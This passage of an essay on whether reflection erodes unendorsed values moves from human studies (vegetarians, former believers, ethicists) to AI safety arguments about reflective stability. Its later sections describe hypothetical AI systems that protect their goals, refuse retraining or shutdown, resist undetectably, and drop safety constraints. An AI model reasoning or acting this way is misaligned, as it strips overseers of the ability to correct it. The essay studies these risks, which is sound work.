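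These people may have had good reasons to approve of desires they could not lose, rather than simply talking themselves into it. Rawls's process allows a person to revise a principle when it conflicts with something she is surer of. A woman who has prayed for ten years to stop loving women, and who then falls happily in love with one, has new evidence about both her attractions and the teaching that condemned them. Many people also changed their minds as their friends, families and some churches changed theirs, so we can't tell how much their own reflection contributed.

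Attractions can change over the years, but there is little sign that they change in the direction a person who disapproves of them would want. The psychologist Lisa Diamond followed 79 non-heterosexual women for ten years and reported in 2008 that two thirds had changed the label they used for their orientation at least once. More women adopted a bisexual or unlabeled identity than gave one up. Some also found that the balance of their attractions had shifted, usually without their trying to change it.

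### Why disapproval has so little influence here

These desires get much of their strength from rewards that do not depend on the person's approval. Sugar tastes sweet to a dieter who regrets eating it, and nicotine affects a smoker's brain whether or not she approves of smoking. Most people become aware of whom they find attractive by adolescence, often before they have settled convictions about it, and the causes seem to be largely outside their control.

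But the desires differ in how far a person can avoid the reward. A smoker's disapproval of her craving can lead her to stop smoking, and abstinence or disappointing experiences may eventually weaken the craving. A dieter can give up cake, but she still has to eat, and hunger will renew her interest in food every day. Someone who is celibate all her life can still enjoy another person's company or notice a beautiful face, so never acting on her attractions would not cut off the reward. This may help explain why people often recover from addictions, while their attractions usually survive long and determined opposition.

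These are also unusually hard cases for the filter claim, because people seek treatment for desires that resist ordinary disapproval, and researchers study the people who seek it. A man's pleasure in gossip may depend much more on what he thinks of himself than these desires do. If he comes to see gossip as cruel, he may feel ashamed halfway through a story and stop enjoying it, and his wish to gossip could then weaken without treatment.

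## Values and habits years after a moral or religious change

People also change their minds about more ordinary values. They give up meat on principle, leave the religion they grew up in, or gradually come to care about different things. Researchers have surveyed many of these people years afterwards and followed some while they changed.

### Vegetarians and the taste of meat

Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, use "moralization" to mean the process by which something morally neutral acquires moral significance. They thought this had happened to smoking in America, partly because people came to believe that smoke harms bystanders. They expected moralization to evoke strong emotions, especially disgust, and to make people dislike whatever they now considered wrong. If so, people who gave up meat for the sake of animals should find it more disgusting,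 and like its taste less, than people who gave it up for their health.

Rozin's team analysed 1987 questionnaires from about a hundred people around the University of Pennsylvania who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it. Thirty-six had started for moral or ecological reasons and 26 for their health. The moral group were more disgusted by meat, averaging 9.9 out of 13.5, compared with 6.9 for the health group. But the two groups rated its taste, smell, texture and appearance similarly. The moral group's ratings came to 13.4 out of 36 and the health group's to 15.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

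One question separated disgust from taste particularly well. People imagined a soup they liked, then rated how much they would like it if a drop of meat broth, too small to taste, had fallen in. Those with more moral reasons for avoiding meat gave the soup lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.51 after controlling for health reasons. The equivalent correlation between moral reasons and liking the taste of meat was −0.02, although people with more moral reasons were more likely to dislike the smell.

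So the moral vegetarians seem to have acquired an extra aversion, apart from any change in how much they liked meat. Their liking had probably fallen too, since a neutral rating on all four qualities would have totaled 20 and both groups averaged well below that. Rozin and colleagues also cite a 1989 book by Paul Amato and Sonia Partridge, who found that 48% of the vegetarians they studied had experienced cravings for meat, which typically faded. Moral vegetarians were as likely to have had these cravings as health vegetarians. If moral disapproval reduced liking for meat, we would expect a larger drop in the moral group. The liking may instead fade in anyone who stops eating meat for long enough.

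The study is small, however, and could have missed a difference in liking as large as 0.8 standard deviations. Nobody measured how much these people had liked meat before they gave it up. Health vegetarians also have a reason to disapprove of their appetite for meat, so the study compares two kinds of disapproval and has no group without any. *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism* (Nuijten, 2024) reviews a plan by Gilad Feldman and colleagues to repeat the study.

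The disgust might also have come first and led people to moral objections. Fessler and colleagues tested this possibility with 945 adults in *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption* (2003). If disgust produces the moral objection, people who are easily disgusted in general should eat less meat, but they ate slightly more. Fessler's team concluded that moral beliefs cause moral vegetarians' disgust, which supports Rozin's account. However, their test would miss people with ordinary sensitivity to disgust who had one horrible experience with meat, and some vegetarians do say they gave up meat after such an experience.

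In Rozin's sample, 53% said they now avoided meat partly because it was disgusting, but only 14% remembered disgust as one of their first reasons. But Feinberg, Kovacheff and two colleagues followed meat eaters over time and found that disgust could help turn meat into a moral issue for people who still ate it. The sociologist Malcolm Hamilton concluded from interviews that ethical concern and revulsion can arise independently, and that ethical concern then heightens revulsion. Moral concern and disgust probably influence each other, to degrees that vary from person to person.

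### What happens to disgust and craving when people cut down

Becker and Lawrence (2021), in *Meat disgust is negatively associated with meat intake*, surveyed 711 British adults and questioned 197 of them again six months later. Changes in how much meat people ate were correlated with changes in how disgusting they found it. Becker, Kozmér and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance*, studied a shorter, more deliberate change in 40 meat eaters who planned to take part in Veganuary, a campaign that encourages people to eat a vegan diet in January. Only 11 avoided meat completely. Those who cut down most tended to show the largest increases in disgust (the two changes had a correlation of −0.44). Disgust in December did not predict how much meat people ate in January, once the researchers adjusted for how much they usually ate. This suggests that the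 disgust followed the change in diet.

The study had no comparison group, and people who had just spent a month trying not to eat meat may have felt they ought to find it disgusting. An Implicit Association Test, which is harder to distort unintentionally, showed no matching change, though 40 people were too few to detect a small one.

Becker and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to find all meat disgusting by default, because it can carry dangerous germs. Eating meat regularly suppresses this disgust, and cutting down releases it. On this theory, a vegetarian's values could lead to disgust simply by getting her to stop eating meat. Health vegetarians should then become as disgusted as moral ones if both abstain equally. This is hard to reconcile with Rozin's results unless the moral group had been abstaining more strictly, which they may have been, since they rejected a wider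 range of animal foods.

Becker's team also discuss an experiment in which Jared Piazza and colleagues randomly assigned people to pledge to avoid meat for 28 days or to a control group. Those who pledged had more cravings for meat during the month than the controls did. Abstinence made the desire more noticeable at first, as it did for the smokers whom Bedi paid to stop. But meat eaters who had already been uneasy about eating meat were less likely to have cravings. This could be because disapproval weakened their cravings, or because they liked meat less to begin with.

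Some liking for meat often remains after years without it. Becker and Lawrence classified 73% of the vegetarians in their survey as disgusted by meat, and the University of Exeter reports that more than 20% still showed a fairly strong liking for it. The two groups could be different people, since the figures add up to less than 100%. *If you're a vegetarian, you might still feel drawn to meat* (University of Aberdeen, 2024) describes a study that raises the possibility that a person can have both reactions at once. The study compared young vegetarian women's automatic tendency to approach pictures of food with that of meat eaters.

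Buttlar, Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *Attitude-Based Self-Regulation*, studied 156 vegetarians who still felt conflicted about eating meat. They had been vegetarian for almost six years on average, and every evening for three weeks they reported any conflict they had felt that day. Those who had been vegetarian for longer had fewer conflicts, but their attitudes to meat were no less positive. That looks more like suppression becoming easier with practice than like the liking for meat eroding. However, the study only included people who had felt a conflict in the previous week, which excluded anyone whose liking had disappeared. Its measure of positive attitudes also combined enjoyment of the taste of meat with beliefs such as that eating it is natural.

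The diaries are also relevant to Brandt's proposal that vivid reminders of the facts weaken a desire. When these vegetarians felt conflicted, the more they reminded themselves of what was bad about meat, the less of it they ate. But they were no less likely to feel conflicted the next day, and they did not report more disgust at the time. People who tried to suppress their thoughts about meat had more conflicts the next day. Three weeks may be too short for repeated reminders to weaken a desire, and these people had presumably been reminding themselves of the same things for years.

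Surveys of vegetarians also leave out people who went back to meat. Faunalytics, which does research for animal charities, reported in 2014 that about five in six Americans who had ever given up meat had started eating it again, more than half of them within a year. If the people who kept craving meat were the ones who went back to it, cravings would be rare among long-term vegetarians even if no one's cravings had ever faded.

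University of Exeter's *Vegetarians’ disgust at eating meat match feelings on eating human flesh* describes evidence that people who reject meat feel disgust at it, whereas people who reject a vegetable usually just dislike the taste. Imitation meat would make a useful test of whether vegetarians also stop liking the taste of meat. A vegetarian who has lost that liking should be indifferent to a soya burger that tastes exactly like beef. If she still likes the taste and is only disgusted by meat, she should enjoy the burger, provided she can forget what it resembles.

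### What former believers keep

In *Religious residue* (2021), Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared people who used to be religious with current believers and people who had never been religious, using nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. The first two studies had about 3,000 and 1,600 participants, and the third used survey data from more than 31,000 people in New Zealand. The former believers generally scored between the other two groups on measures of religious behaviour and of how people thought and felt about God. They also remained fairly likely to do voluntary work after they stopped identifying as religious.

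In another paper the same year, Van Tongeren and colleagues measured how much people cared about loyalty, authority, purity, harm and fairness. Former believers again came in between, and there were signs that the residue fades with time after people leave their religion.

Suppose current believers average 8 on some scale of religious feeling and people who were never religious average 2. Former believers should also average 2 if reflection filtered out religious feelings completely, and 8 if it had no effect. Slow erosion would produce an average in between, such as 5, that drifts towards 2 over the years.

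But half of the former believers might still be at 8 while the other half had dropped to 2, and their average would also be 5. We could check whether individual scores cluster in the middle or at the two ends. People who leave a religion may also have been lukewarm for years beforehand, and might have scored 5 while still going to church. Only a study that measured them before they left could rule this out. Even if people who left longer ago score lower, their values may not have eroded, because they could have been less devout to begin with than those who left recently.

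It is also unclear how much of the residue former believers disapprove of. Most of them presumably still think volunteering is good, so the filter claim gives no reason to expect them to stop. The science writer Emma Young points out that volunteering may be an important part of someone's identity whether or not they are religious. People also leave for different reasons. The Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* describes Americans who stopped calling themselves evangelical after the 2016 election but may have gone on believing in God, which would not be a case of an unendorsed value surviving.

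Fear of damnation would make a better test, because hardly anyone who has stopped believing in hell wants to keep fearing it. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examines these darker parts of religion, which earlier research had largely neglected. If a woman who is certain there is no hell still feels dread when she skips church on Easter Sunday, she has an aversion that she neither considers justified nor wants.

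Different parts of a religion may also fade at different speeds. Two researchers of religion who worked with Van Tongeren explain in an article for Religion News Service that religion affects people's values by shaping how they think, giving them habits such as prayer, and surrounding them with other believers. Someone who leaves can stop praying the same day, but she may keep her religious friends for years, and their approval could sustain values she would otherwise lose. Her ways of thinking may last longest, as they do for Masha, Aronowitz's invented atheist, who still sorts her lunches into meat and dairy.

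### Do ethicists live by their conclusions?

Former believers may not have thought very hard about the values they keep. Moral philosophers reflect on values for a living, so Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked whether they act on their conclusions. In 2014, they published a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at American universities. These were the results for meat:

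| Group | Said that regularly eating mammals is morally bad | Had eaten one at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but not clearly less likely to have eaten it for dinner. The ethicists did not behave unequivocally better on any of the survey's eight topics, which included voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with one's mother.

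One reply is that people's reports of their own behaviour are unreliable. Schwitzgebel and Rust had anticipated this and checked some answers against other evidence, such as voting records and whether professors replied to emails that appeared to come from students. They had no similar way to check what people said they ate for dinner. But an ethicist who has just condemned eating meat has a reason to forget having eaten it the night before, so accurate answers would probably have shown more ethicists eating meat.

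Another reply is that people may take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and would behave worse if they hadn't. A survey that questions people only once cannot rule this out. The suggestion is reasonable for honesty or generosity, but for eating meat it would require future ethicists to have been unusually fond of meat, which seems unlikely.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and published their results in 2019. Among 417 professors, the ethicists again behaved no better than the others on most topics. The exception was vegetarianism, on which the ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less meat. This finding fits better with the Riverside experiment, in which students bought less meat after a class on the subject. Reflection may affect behaviour more where vegetarian food is easy to find and colleagues have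 also stopped eating meat.

These surveys are weaker evidence about erosion than about conduct. An ethicist who thinks that eating beef is wrong but orders it anyway hasn't lost her taste for it. But, like the Riverside students, she may not want to lose it, and we don't know how much she would have enjoyed beef if she had gone into another field.

### How one value's rise affects the others

According to the filter claim, a person's values put pressure on one another. The best long-term evidence for this comes from research on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten broad values in a circle. Neighboring values have compatible aims, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Benevolence (concern for the welfare of friends) and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) are opposite power and achievement. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security,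 conformity and tradition. Hedonism lies between stimulation and achievement.

Researchers often measure these values with short descriptions of imaginary people. PsyPost's *Vegetarians tend to value achievement and power more than meat eaters* explains that respondents say how similar each person is to them, and their answers indicate how important each value is to them. That survey compared vegetarians with meat eaters, and comparing groups can't show whether one value weakens another within the same person. For that, we need studies that survey the same people more than once.

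Anat Bardi and colleagues published four such studies in 2009, with gaps of three months to two years. When one value became more important to someone, its neighbours on the circle tended to rise slightly and its opposites to fall. For example, a student who came to care more about power would typically come to care a little more about achievement and less about universalism. People whose lives had changed more also changed more in their values.

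Part of this could come from how researchers calculate the scores. Some people rate everything as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their rating of each value. The ten adjusted scores must then add up to zero, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. If ten values changed independently and by similar amounts, this adjustment would produce a correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11, between the changes in any two of them. That correlation would be the same for neighbours and opposites, so the adjustment cannot explain why neighbours rise together.

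Experiments suggest that the pressure is causal. In 2009, Gregory Maio and colleagues reported using a method like Rokeach's to change how important people considered particular values. The opposite values became less important, although the researchers had not tried to change those. In a later study, Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed 270 young Italians from the age of 20 to 28 and found that their values changed in ways that broadly followed Schwartz's circle. Participants mostly kept their place relative to one another, so those who cared most about tradition at 20 usually still did at 28.

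One value can weaken another without any reflection. A woman who takes a job in sales may spend her evenings competing for commissions instead of helping her neighbours. Because achievement brings her more rewards than benevolence, she comes to value achievement more and benevolence less, whatever she thinks of either. In 2014, Bardi and another group of colleagues published research on police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new lives at the start, which suggests that they had chosen those lives partly because of their values. Values then changed most among the migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways, and circumstances explain that pattern more easily than reflection does.

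As with Rokeach's rankings, a changed score may reflect a change only in what someone endorses. For example, a man whose score for power falls may still feel envious whenever a colleague is promoted.

To separate the effects of reflection from those of circumstances, researchers would have to ask people which of their values they wish were weaker, then see whether those values weaken more than others. Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley did something similar with personality traits, such as how outgoing or anxious a person is. In two studies published in 2015, students said which traits they wanted to change and described their personalities repeatedly over 16 weeks. Those who wanted to become more outgoing, for instance, tended to report becoming slightly more so. This is close to what the filter claim predicts, though people who hope to change may also be quick to see signs that they have.

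In a 2019 study, Hudson and another group of colleagues followed 377 students for 15 weeks and let them choose small weekly challenges, such as greeting a stranger. The more challenges students completed, the more their traits changed in the direction they wanted. Accepting challenges without completing them did not help. The students' wishes therefore seem to have changed their traits mainly by leading them to behave differently, much as the unwilling smoker's disapproval may weaken her craving only if it leads her to do something about it.

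## Arguments about reflective stability in AI systems

Hudson's students could change their personalities only by practising, but a future AI system might be able to change its values more directly, by editing its own program or designing its replacement. Writers on AI safety have therefore asked which values are reflectively stable, meaning that an agent would keep them if it could examine and change itself. Most of their arguments concern systems far more capable than any they had seen, so the arguments rely on simplified agents and imagined cases.

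### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system will try to protect its utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. He gives an example in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). Someone tries to make a chess-playing robot care about checkers as well, and the robot resists. The reasoning has four steps:

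1. The robot chooses whatever action it expects to lead to the most chess.
2. Accepting a new goal is one of the actions it can choose or refuse.
3. If it came to care about checkers, it would spend time on checkers and play less chess.
4. It judges this prospect by its present goal, which gives checkers no weight, so it refuses.

The robot needs no special attachment to its goal. It resists for the same reason that it would stop someone from hiding the chessboard.

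Omohundro allows a few exceptions, in which an agent serves its goals by changing them. A very poor system might accept a marketer's payment to adopt the goal of promoting his products, and a defeated military system would give up some of its original goals to avoid being destroyed.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute part of the argument for instrumental convergence. They hold that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational, because it then no longer has a goal that it is failing to pursue. But this objection is about what rationality requires, not what an agent will do. If engineers build a robot that plans ahead and picks whatever leads to the most chess being played, it will refuse to have that goal changed, whether or not a rational agent could accept the change. A robot that considered only its next action would have no such reason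 to refuse.

### What the argument leaves open

The chess robot has one goal, but Omohundro recognised that realistic systems would have several. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he considers a robot that is supposed to play both chess and checkers and must decide how to weigh them. He expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals in this way. Once the robot has settled on weights, his argument implies that it will protect both goals, since losing either would lower its score. But the argument doesn't cover how the robot chooses the weights, and a minor goal could disappear at that stage.

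Suppose training has left the robot with a habit of playing chess for 80 hours a week and checkers for 20. It could delete its taste for checkers and play chess for all 100 hours. If it counts an hour of checkers as worth *c* hours of chess, its present week is worth 80 + 20*c* hours of chess and the edited week 100. It will keep the taste if *c* is greater than 1 and delete it if *c* is less than 1.

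A utility function supplies a value for *c*, but a collection of learned habits may not. If the robot cares about checkers only when it sees a checkers board, *c* might be 3 in front of a board and close to 0 when it is studying its own code. The result then depends on where the robot is when it decides. It could also delete its taste for checkers without disapproving of it, much as Ruthenis's psychopath might delete an urge that was always outweighed.

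### Turner's story about diamonds

Shard theorists apply Omohundro's reasoning to parts of an agent. As the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen understands their account, a shard that favours paperclips will oppose any action that would remove it from the mind, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how this might work through a story about an AI that learns to care about diamonds early in training and still cares about them after it becomes far more capable than people. He chose diamonds to set aside the question of which values an AI ought to have. The AI in the story kills everyone, and Turner says he made up many of the details.

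The developers start with a network that already has a detailed model of the world, including a concept of diamonds. They reward it for approaching a diamond, then replace the diamond with other objects and penalise it for approaching those. Later they set it harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess, and put a diamond at the end of each. These tasks also build shards for power, reward, games and human approval, but the diamond shard grows the most because a diamond is nearby whenever the system receives a reward.

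Eventually the system understands its own training well enough to predict that some experiences would make it care less about diamonds. It avoids those experiences because it rejects any plan it expects to lead to fewer diamonds. It might also set up "tripwires" that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values start to drift.

Finally, the system makes its values consistent. Turner imagines it going to look at some nearby diamonds and missing a brief chance to acquire 100 distant ones. It could have acquired the distant ones first and still looked at the nearby ones afterwards. The shards involved would all do better under a policy that avoided such mistakes, so the system combines them into a single stable utility function. Turner calls this a "values handshake".

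Only shards that are active at the time take part in the handshake. The shard for human approval is weak, and it is mostly active near people in situations like those of early training. By the time of the handshake, the system has taken over the world. So even if the system's concern for diamonds survives, the process does not guarantee that it will go on caring about human approval.

### Soares's reply and Turner's answer

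Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the outcome would depend heavily on how the system resolved its internal conflicts. He wrote that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or to care less about people in front of her. Soares also imagined a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but that doesn't mean the enjoyment will survive reflection.

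Turner agreed that strength is not enough, though he thought people are somewhat more likely to endorse things they often enjoy. He added that an agent will keep a shard that conflicts with its other values only if the shard is also active in many situations, including during reflection. A person's pleasure in mockery might be strong during an argument but absent when she thinks about her character, so her kindness could lead her to find a way to remove it. This view is close to the filter claim but adds the condition that the values doing the filtering must be active when the agent reflects.

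Turner also distinguished direct opposition from competition for resources. An agent that wants to make both diamonds and staples has to divide its energy and materials between them, but neither aim opposes the other. It could, perhaps, use one kind of comet for staples and another for diamonds. Mockery is different because it hurts people whom kindness would protect. His answer therefore implies that minor values can survive competition but may not survive opposition from a powerful value.

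Turner's argument that the system would keep valuing diamonds works if the system already bases its decisions mainly on diamonds, because it would then reject a utility function that produced none. Soares doubted that training would get that far, since it might instead produce a mixture of interests in things that merely correlated with reward. Turner accepted that the diamond shard might not form properly, and thought this was one of the main ways his story could fail. Both allowed that reflection can remove a value, and neither had a method for predicting which values it would remove.

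One commenter on the exchange proposed that the agent would end up caring mostly about whatever was most closely connected with its reflective thinking. A desire to gain power or to find things out might then survive, because it would already be involved in planning. The agent would plan around its safety training, as the commenter plans around his urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees some. Another commenter suggested rewarding the agent for reaching the right conclusion while it reflected. That might work early in training, but an agent that understood what its trainers wanted could learn to give the right answer without believing it.

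### How minor values could disappear

In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022), Thomas Kwa and David Udell looked for ways that a plan based on shard theory could fail. The plan was to train a system until it had strong shards for accepting human correction, then make it more intelligent and let its values settle. They identified several ways that these shards could lose their influence:

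- A shard may respond only to certain observations. If a system learns to be helpful when it sees a person asking for help, the shard may never become active in a world where nobody asks in that way.
- A shard may have a goal but do nothing to protect it, so that the rest of the system overwrites it.
- Training may make other shards more intelligent while the ones for accepting correction stay simple, and the simple ones then lose their hold on the system.

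The last two possibilities add a condition to Omohundro's argument. An agent has a reason to protect a goal only if the part of the agent that has the goal can recognise a threat to it and influence the response. A simple aversion to lying, for example, might weigh against every lie the system considered telling but not against a technical change that would remove the aversion.

Kwa also doubted that competition between shards explains how people form their values. He cares about animal suffering partly because his culture admires such concern, and partly because he noticed that animal suffering resembles human suffering. He then went vegan for a month for "moral clarity", and decided that he trusted his moral intuitions more when he no longer associated animals with food. If AI systems also form values in several ways, studying how shards compete would only partly explain those values.

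*Value drift threat models* considers what happens when a system designs its own successor. This task may activate different values from ordinary work, just as people who value fun often forget about it when they write moral philosophy. The same shift could happen again each time a new system designs the next. An interest in power or in building tools would probably survive many generations, because it is useful to almost any system. Concern for people lacks this advantage, and each new system may also understand it a little differently.

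The essay also suggests that a few shards may have most of the influence. Suppose an agent has 1,000 shards, and the influence of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The top ten then have about 39% of the total influence. The other 990 could outweigh them if they were all active and opposed the same change, so the agent's minor values could be safe. If influence is instead proportional to 1 divided by the square of the rank, the top ten have about 94%. A successor that kept only those ten would behave almost exactly as before, so the minor values could disappear almost unnoticed.

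In a comment on this essay, the researcher Seth Herd wrote that reflective stability was likely to hold only for the most central goal or shard, and that "for everything else we have no idea". He didn't think even the central one was guaranteed to survive years of learning and designing successors. He has observed elsewhere that people seem to keep several important values for most of their lives, and that many who lose their religion still want to help others. But people live for only a few decades and can't do much to edit themselves.

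In 2025, Herd suggested that an agent might settle its values suddenly. Once it noticed that its goals compete for time and effort, it would have a reason to rank them and to stop its future self from changing the ranking. He had once hoped this would preserve the goals developers had given it. He came to think that outcome less likely, because the agent would first want to work out which of its goals mattered most, and examining them could change them.

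### Would a system go on accepting correction?

Researchers call a system corrigible if it allows people to correct it, for example by retraining it or shutting it down. Omohundro's reasoning suggests that a system's other values may conflict with its willingness to accept correction. If the system mainly wants diamonds, retraining might make it want something else, and a shutdown would end its work. Turner thinks this kind of direct conflict can remove a shard. Dale and Saad (2024) add in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that if developers punish the resistance they can detect, they give the system a reason to resist undetectably or to wait.

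The value may also hinder the system more as the system improves. Kwa imagines a system in which some shards search for effective plans while others reject any plan that works against people. He expects a more powerful search to produce a smaller share of acceptable plans, so a system that kept its constraints might do little that is useful. A willingness to accept correction could then resemble the smoker's craving, a tendency left over from past rewards that most of the agent's other values oppose.

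A system might instead have learned to follow people's instructions in nearly everything it does, and want diamonds only because someone asked for them. Refusing correction would then conflict with its most central value, so Omohundro's argument would favour staying willing to accept it. Even a weak constraint might last if enough other values depended on it. In Armstrong's arithmetic, a constraint with a weight of 20 falls to 0 if it comes last in the order and a value with a weight of 50 completely disapproves of it. But if five other values, each with a weight of 15, half endorse it, they add 5 × 0.5 × 15 = 37.5, and the constraint keeps a weight of 7.5.

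Training might create such links if a system used people's corrections to learn what counts as honest, careful or useful work. Removing its respect for correction would then make it worse at things it cared about. But a system could still accept help with its work while refusing to have its goals changed, so developers would need to make sure the links covered both kinds of correction. A system that valued accepting correction might also protect that value, even from a developer who wanted to remove it.

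### Alignment that depends on not reflecting

In 2024, James Lucassen distinguished two ways of making AI systems behave well. Reflective alignment aims to give a system good values that it would still hold after examining them. Unreflective alignment aims for good behaviour without requiring it to survive such an examination. He thinks most current work is unreflective. When researchers say that training has made a chatbot more aligned, they usually mean that it is friendly more often and harder to trick, not that it would reach good conclusions if it thought about its values for a very long time.

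Lucassen considers unreflective alignment more promising on the whole, because developers don't have to get a system's values exactly right. But they have to prevent thoughts that would make it change its mind. This might fail because long tasks require an ability he calls "stepping back", which means giving up on an approach and returning to the larger aim. For example, a man fumbling for a light switch may start feeling along the wall methodically, then give up and fetch his phone. A system that learned to do this in every kind of task might also step back from following instructions and ask why it followed them.

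This would be harmful only if four claims were true: that long tasks require stepping back, that the ability spreads widely, that it leads a system to reflect on its values, and that reflection undoes its good behaviour. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%. Lucassen is very uncertain, and he points to people as a counterexample, since they constantly step back in small matters but can spend years on a career without asking whether they still want it.

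The filter claim matters for this choice. If reflection tends to weaken unendorsed values, developers who rely on unreflective alignment have to stop a system from reflecting, or at least from acting on its conclusions. If unendorsed values usually persist, as many cravings and prejudices do in people, a system might decide that its constraints were arbitrary and still obey them.

### Byrnes on the source of endorsement

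All these arguments assume that an AI could judge some of its values by others, roughly as people do. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned this assumption in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. People feel that the desires they endorse differ in kind from urges such as hunger. Byrnes traces this feeling to an innate reward he calls Approval Reward.

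When a friend is pleased with us, we feel good. Byrnes thinks this reward spreads to reactions we only imagine, including how the friend would react to our desires if she could read our minds. Suppose a smoker imagines someone she admires watching her reach for a cigarette. She feels ashamed of the craving and wishes she didn't have it. On his account, the desires we endorse are roughly those that would impress our friends and idols, and they can change if our friends come to admire different things.

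An AI without Approval Reward would judge its desires by their effects, and the main effect of wanting something is that one becomes more likely to get it. A system that wants diamonds therefore has a reason to keep wanting them, and its higher-order attitudes will match its first-order values. Byrnes expects reflection to make such a system better at getting what it wants without changing its desires much. A system with something like Approval Reward might change more than people do, because it would have more ways to alter itself.

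Byrnes doesn't think developers could produce the human pattern just by rewarding good behaviour. He expects that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following the rules, the robot would learn to want her to notice rather than to take pride in following them.

Byrnes's theory fits the way many people came to accept their same-sex attractions as the people around them became more accepting. It has more trouble explaining Milyavskaya's finding that students felt less tempted when they had made a goal their own than when guilt or outside pressure drove them. Approval Reward seems to produce both pride and guilt, so Byrnes would need another difference between them to explain why only one was associated with weaker temptation. He also describes the brain circuit responsible as a hypothesis.

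Even without Approval Reward, an AI could have a reason to remove one of its values. If it wanted diamonds but also had a habit of stopping to play video games, it would get fewer diamonds because of the habit. The reasoning that makes it want to keep wanting diamonds would also make it want to lose the habit. Byrnes accepts that such a system might feel torn between conflicting desires, though he doesn't expect the internal battles that people have. If he is right, we have less reason to expect an AI to be ashamed of its desires, but the kind of conflict Soares and Turner discussed is still possible.

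Byrnes is less definite about language models, because they learn largely by imitating people. They behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists expect the resemblance to break down as the models become more powerful. He takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence.

### Whether safe motives must be human-like

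In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI with unfamiliar values isn't necessarily dangerous. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that training will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system acting on those drives would create a world with almost nothing people value.

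Carlsmith accepts that this could happen if a system pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power. But he thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to deceive people or seize control. Such a system would need to reject harmful actions only in the situations it actually meets. He compares it to software that recognises cats, which can be reliable enough for ordinary use even if it makes mistakes about peculiar pictures that would never fool a person.

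If Carlsmith is right, a system's constraints don't have to come from anything like human conscience or survive unlimited reflection, but they still have to survive whatever reflection the system does while it works. He acknowledges that a system with some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its constraints don't cover. He also says that strange motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations, and that relying on such a system to refuse power would be extremely dangerous.

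### Values lost to an argument about their origins

A system might also lose a value because it learned where the value came from. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that we have some of our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that this gives us no reason to think the values are correct. They compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

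An AI could find similar arguments about itself. It would know that people chose its initial values, and that people are products of evolution who often influence others by means other than good reasons. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the relevant ideas from its training data, because those ideas are scattered through other material it needs to learn. If it first encountered the arguments after its release, it might change its values then. Training it to accept some of the arguments carries a different risk, because a system that learned to reject prejudice against other species as a product of tribal instincts might go on to reject special concern for friends and family.

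In "value tampering", a system looks for arguments that will change its values in a direction it already prefers, such as toward values that are easier to satisfy. It would then be using reflection to justify a change it already wanted rather than to test its values, much like a smoker who reads only articles that doubt the dangers of smoking.

These arguments threaten a value's justification, but a value can stay strong without one. Haidt's students kept condemning Julie and Mark after running out of reasons to. The risk of losing a value is greatest for a system that acts only on values it thinks it can justify, and a system trained to reason carefully about ethics might come closer to this than most people do. Dale and Saad would prefer developers to err toward systems that change too little in response to such arguments, provided that people could correct them later. They also suggest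 giving power to a group of AI systems with different outlooks that could act only when most or all of them agreed. An argument that changed one member's values would then be less likely to change what the group did.

### Where the comparison with people holds

Comparing AI systems with people is most useful for understanding how values form and conflict. In both, reward can build tendencies that are active only in some situations, and the order of experiences may affect which tendencies become established. The comparison is less reliable for predicting what happens after an agent disapproves of one of its values.

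A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. A value stored in those weights can't erode during use, however often the system concludes that the value is bad. The system can still write down its conclusion and act on it, but this would only suppress the value, and the suppression could end if the system lost the note. One of Herd's readers compared the training to follow instructions with thirst, which people cannot reason themselves out of. Herd answered that hunger strikers refuse food, sometimes until they die. Both points seem right, since an agent can act on a conclusion and still have the tendency that the conclusion opposes. Developers would make lasting changes more likely by letting a system keep long-term notes or by training it further on its own work.

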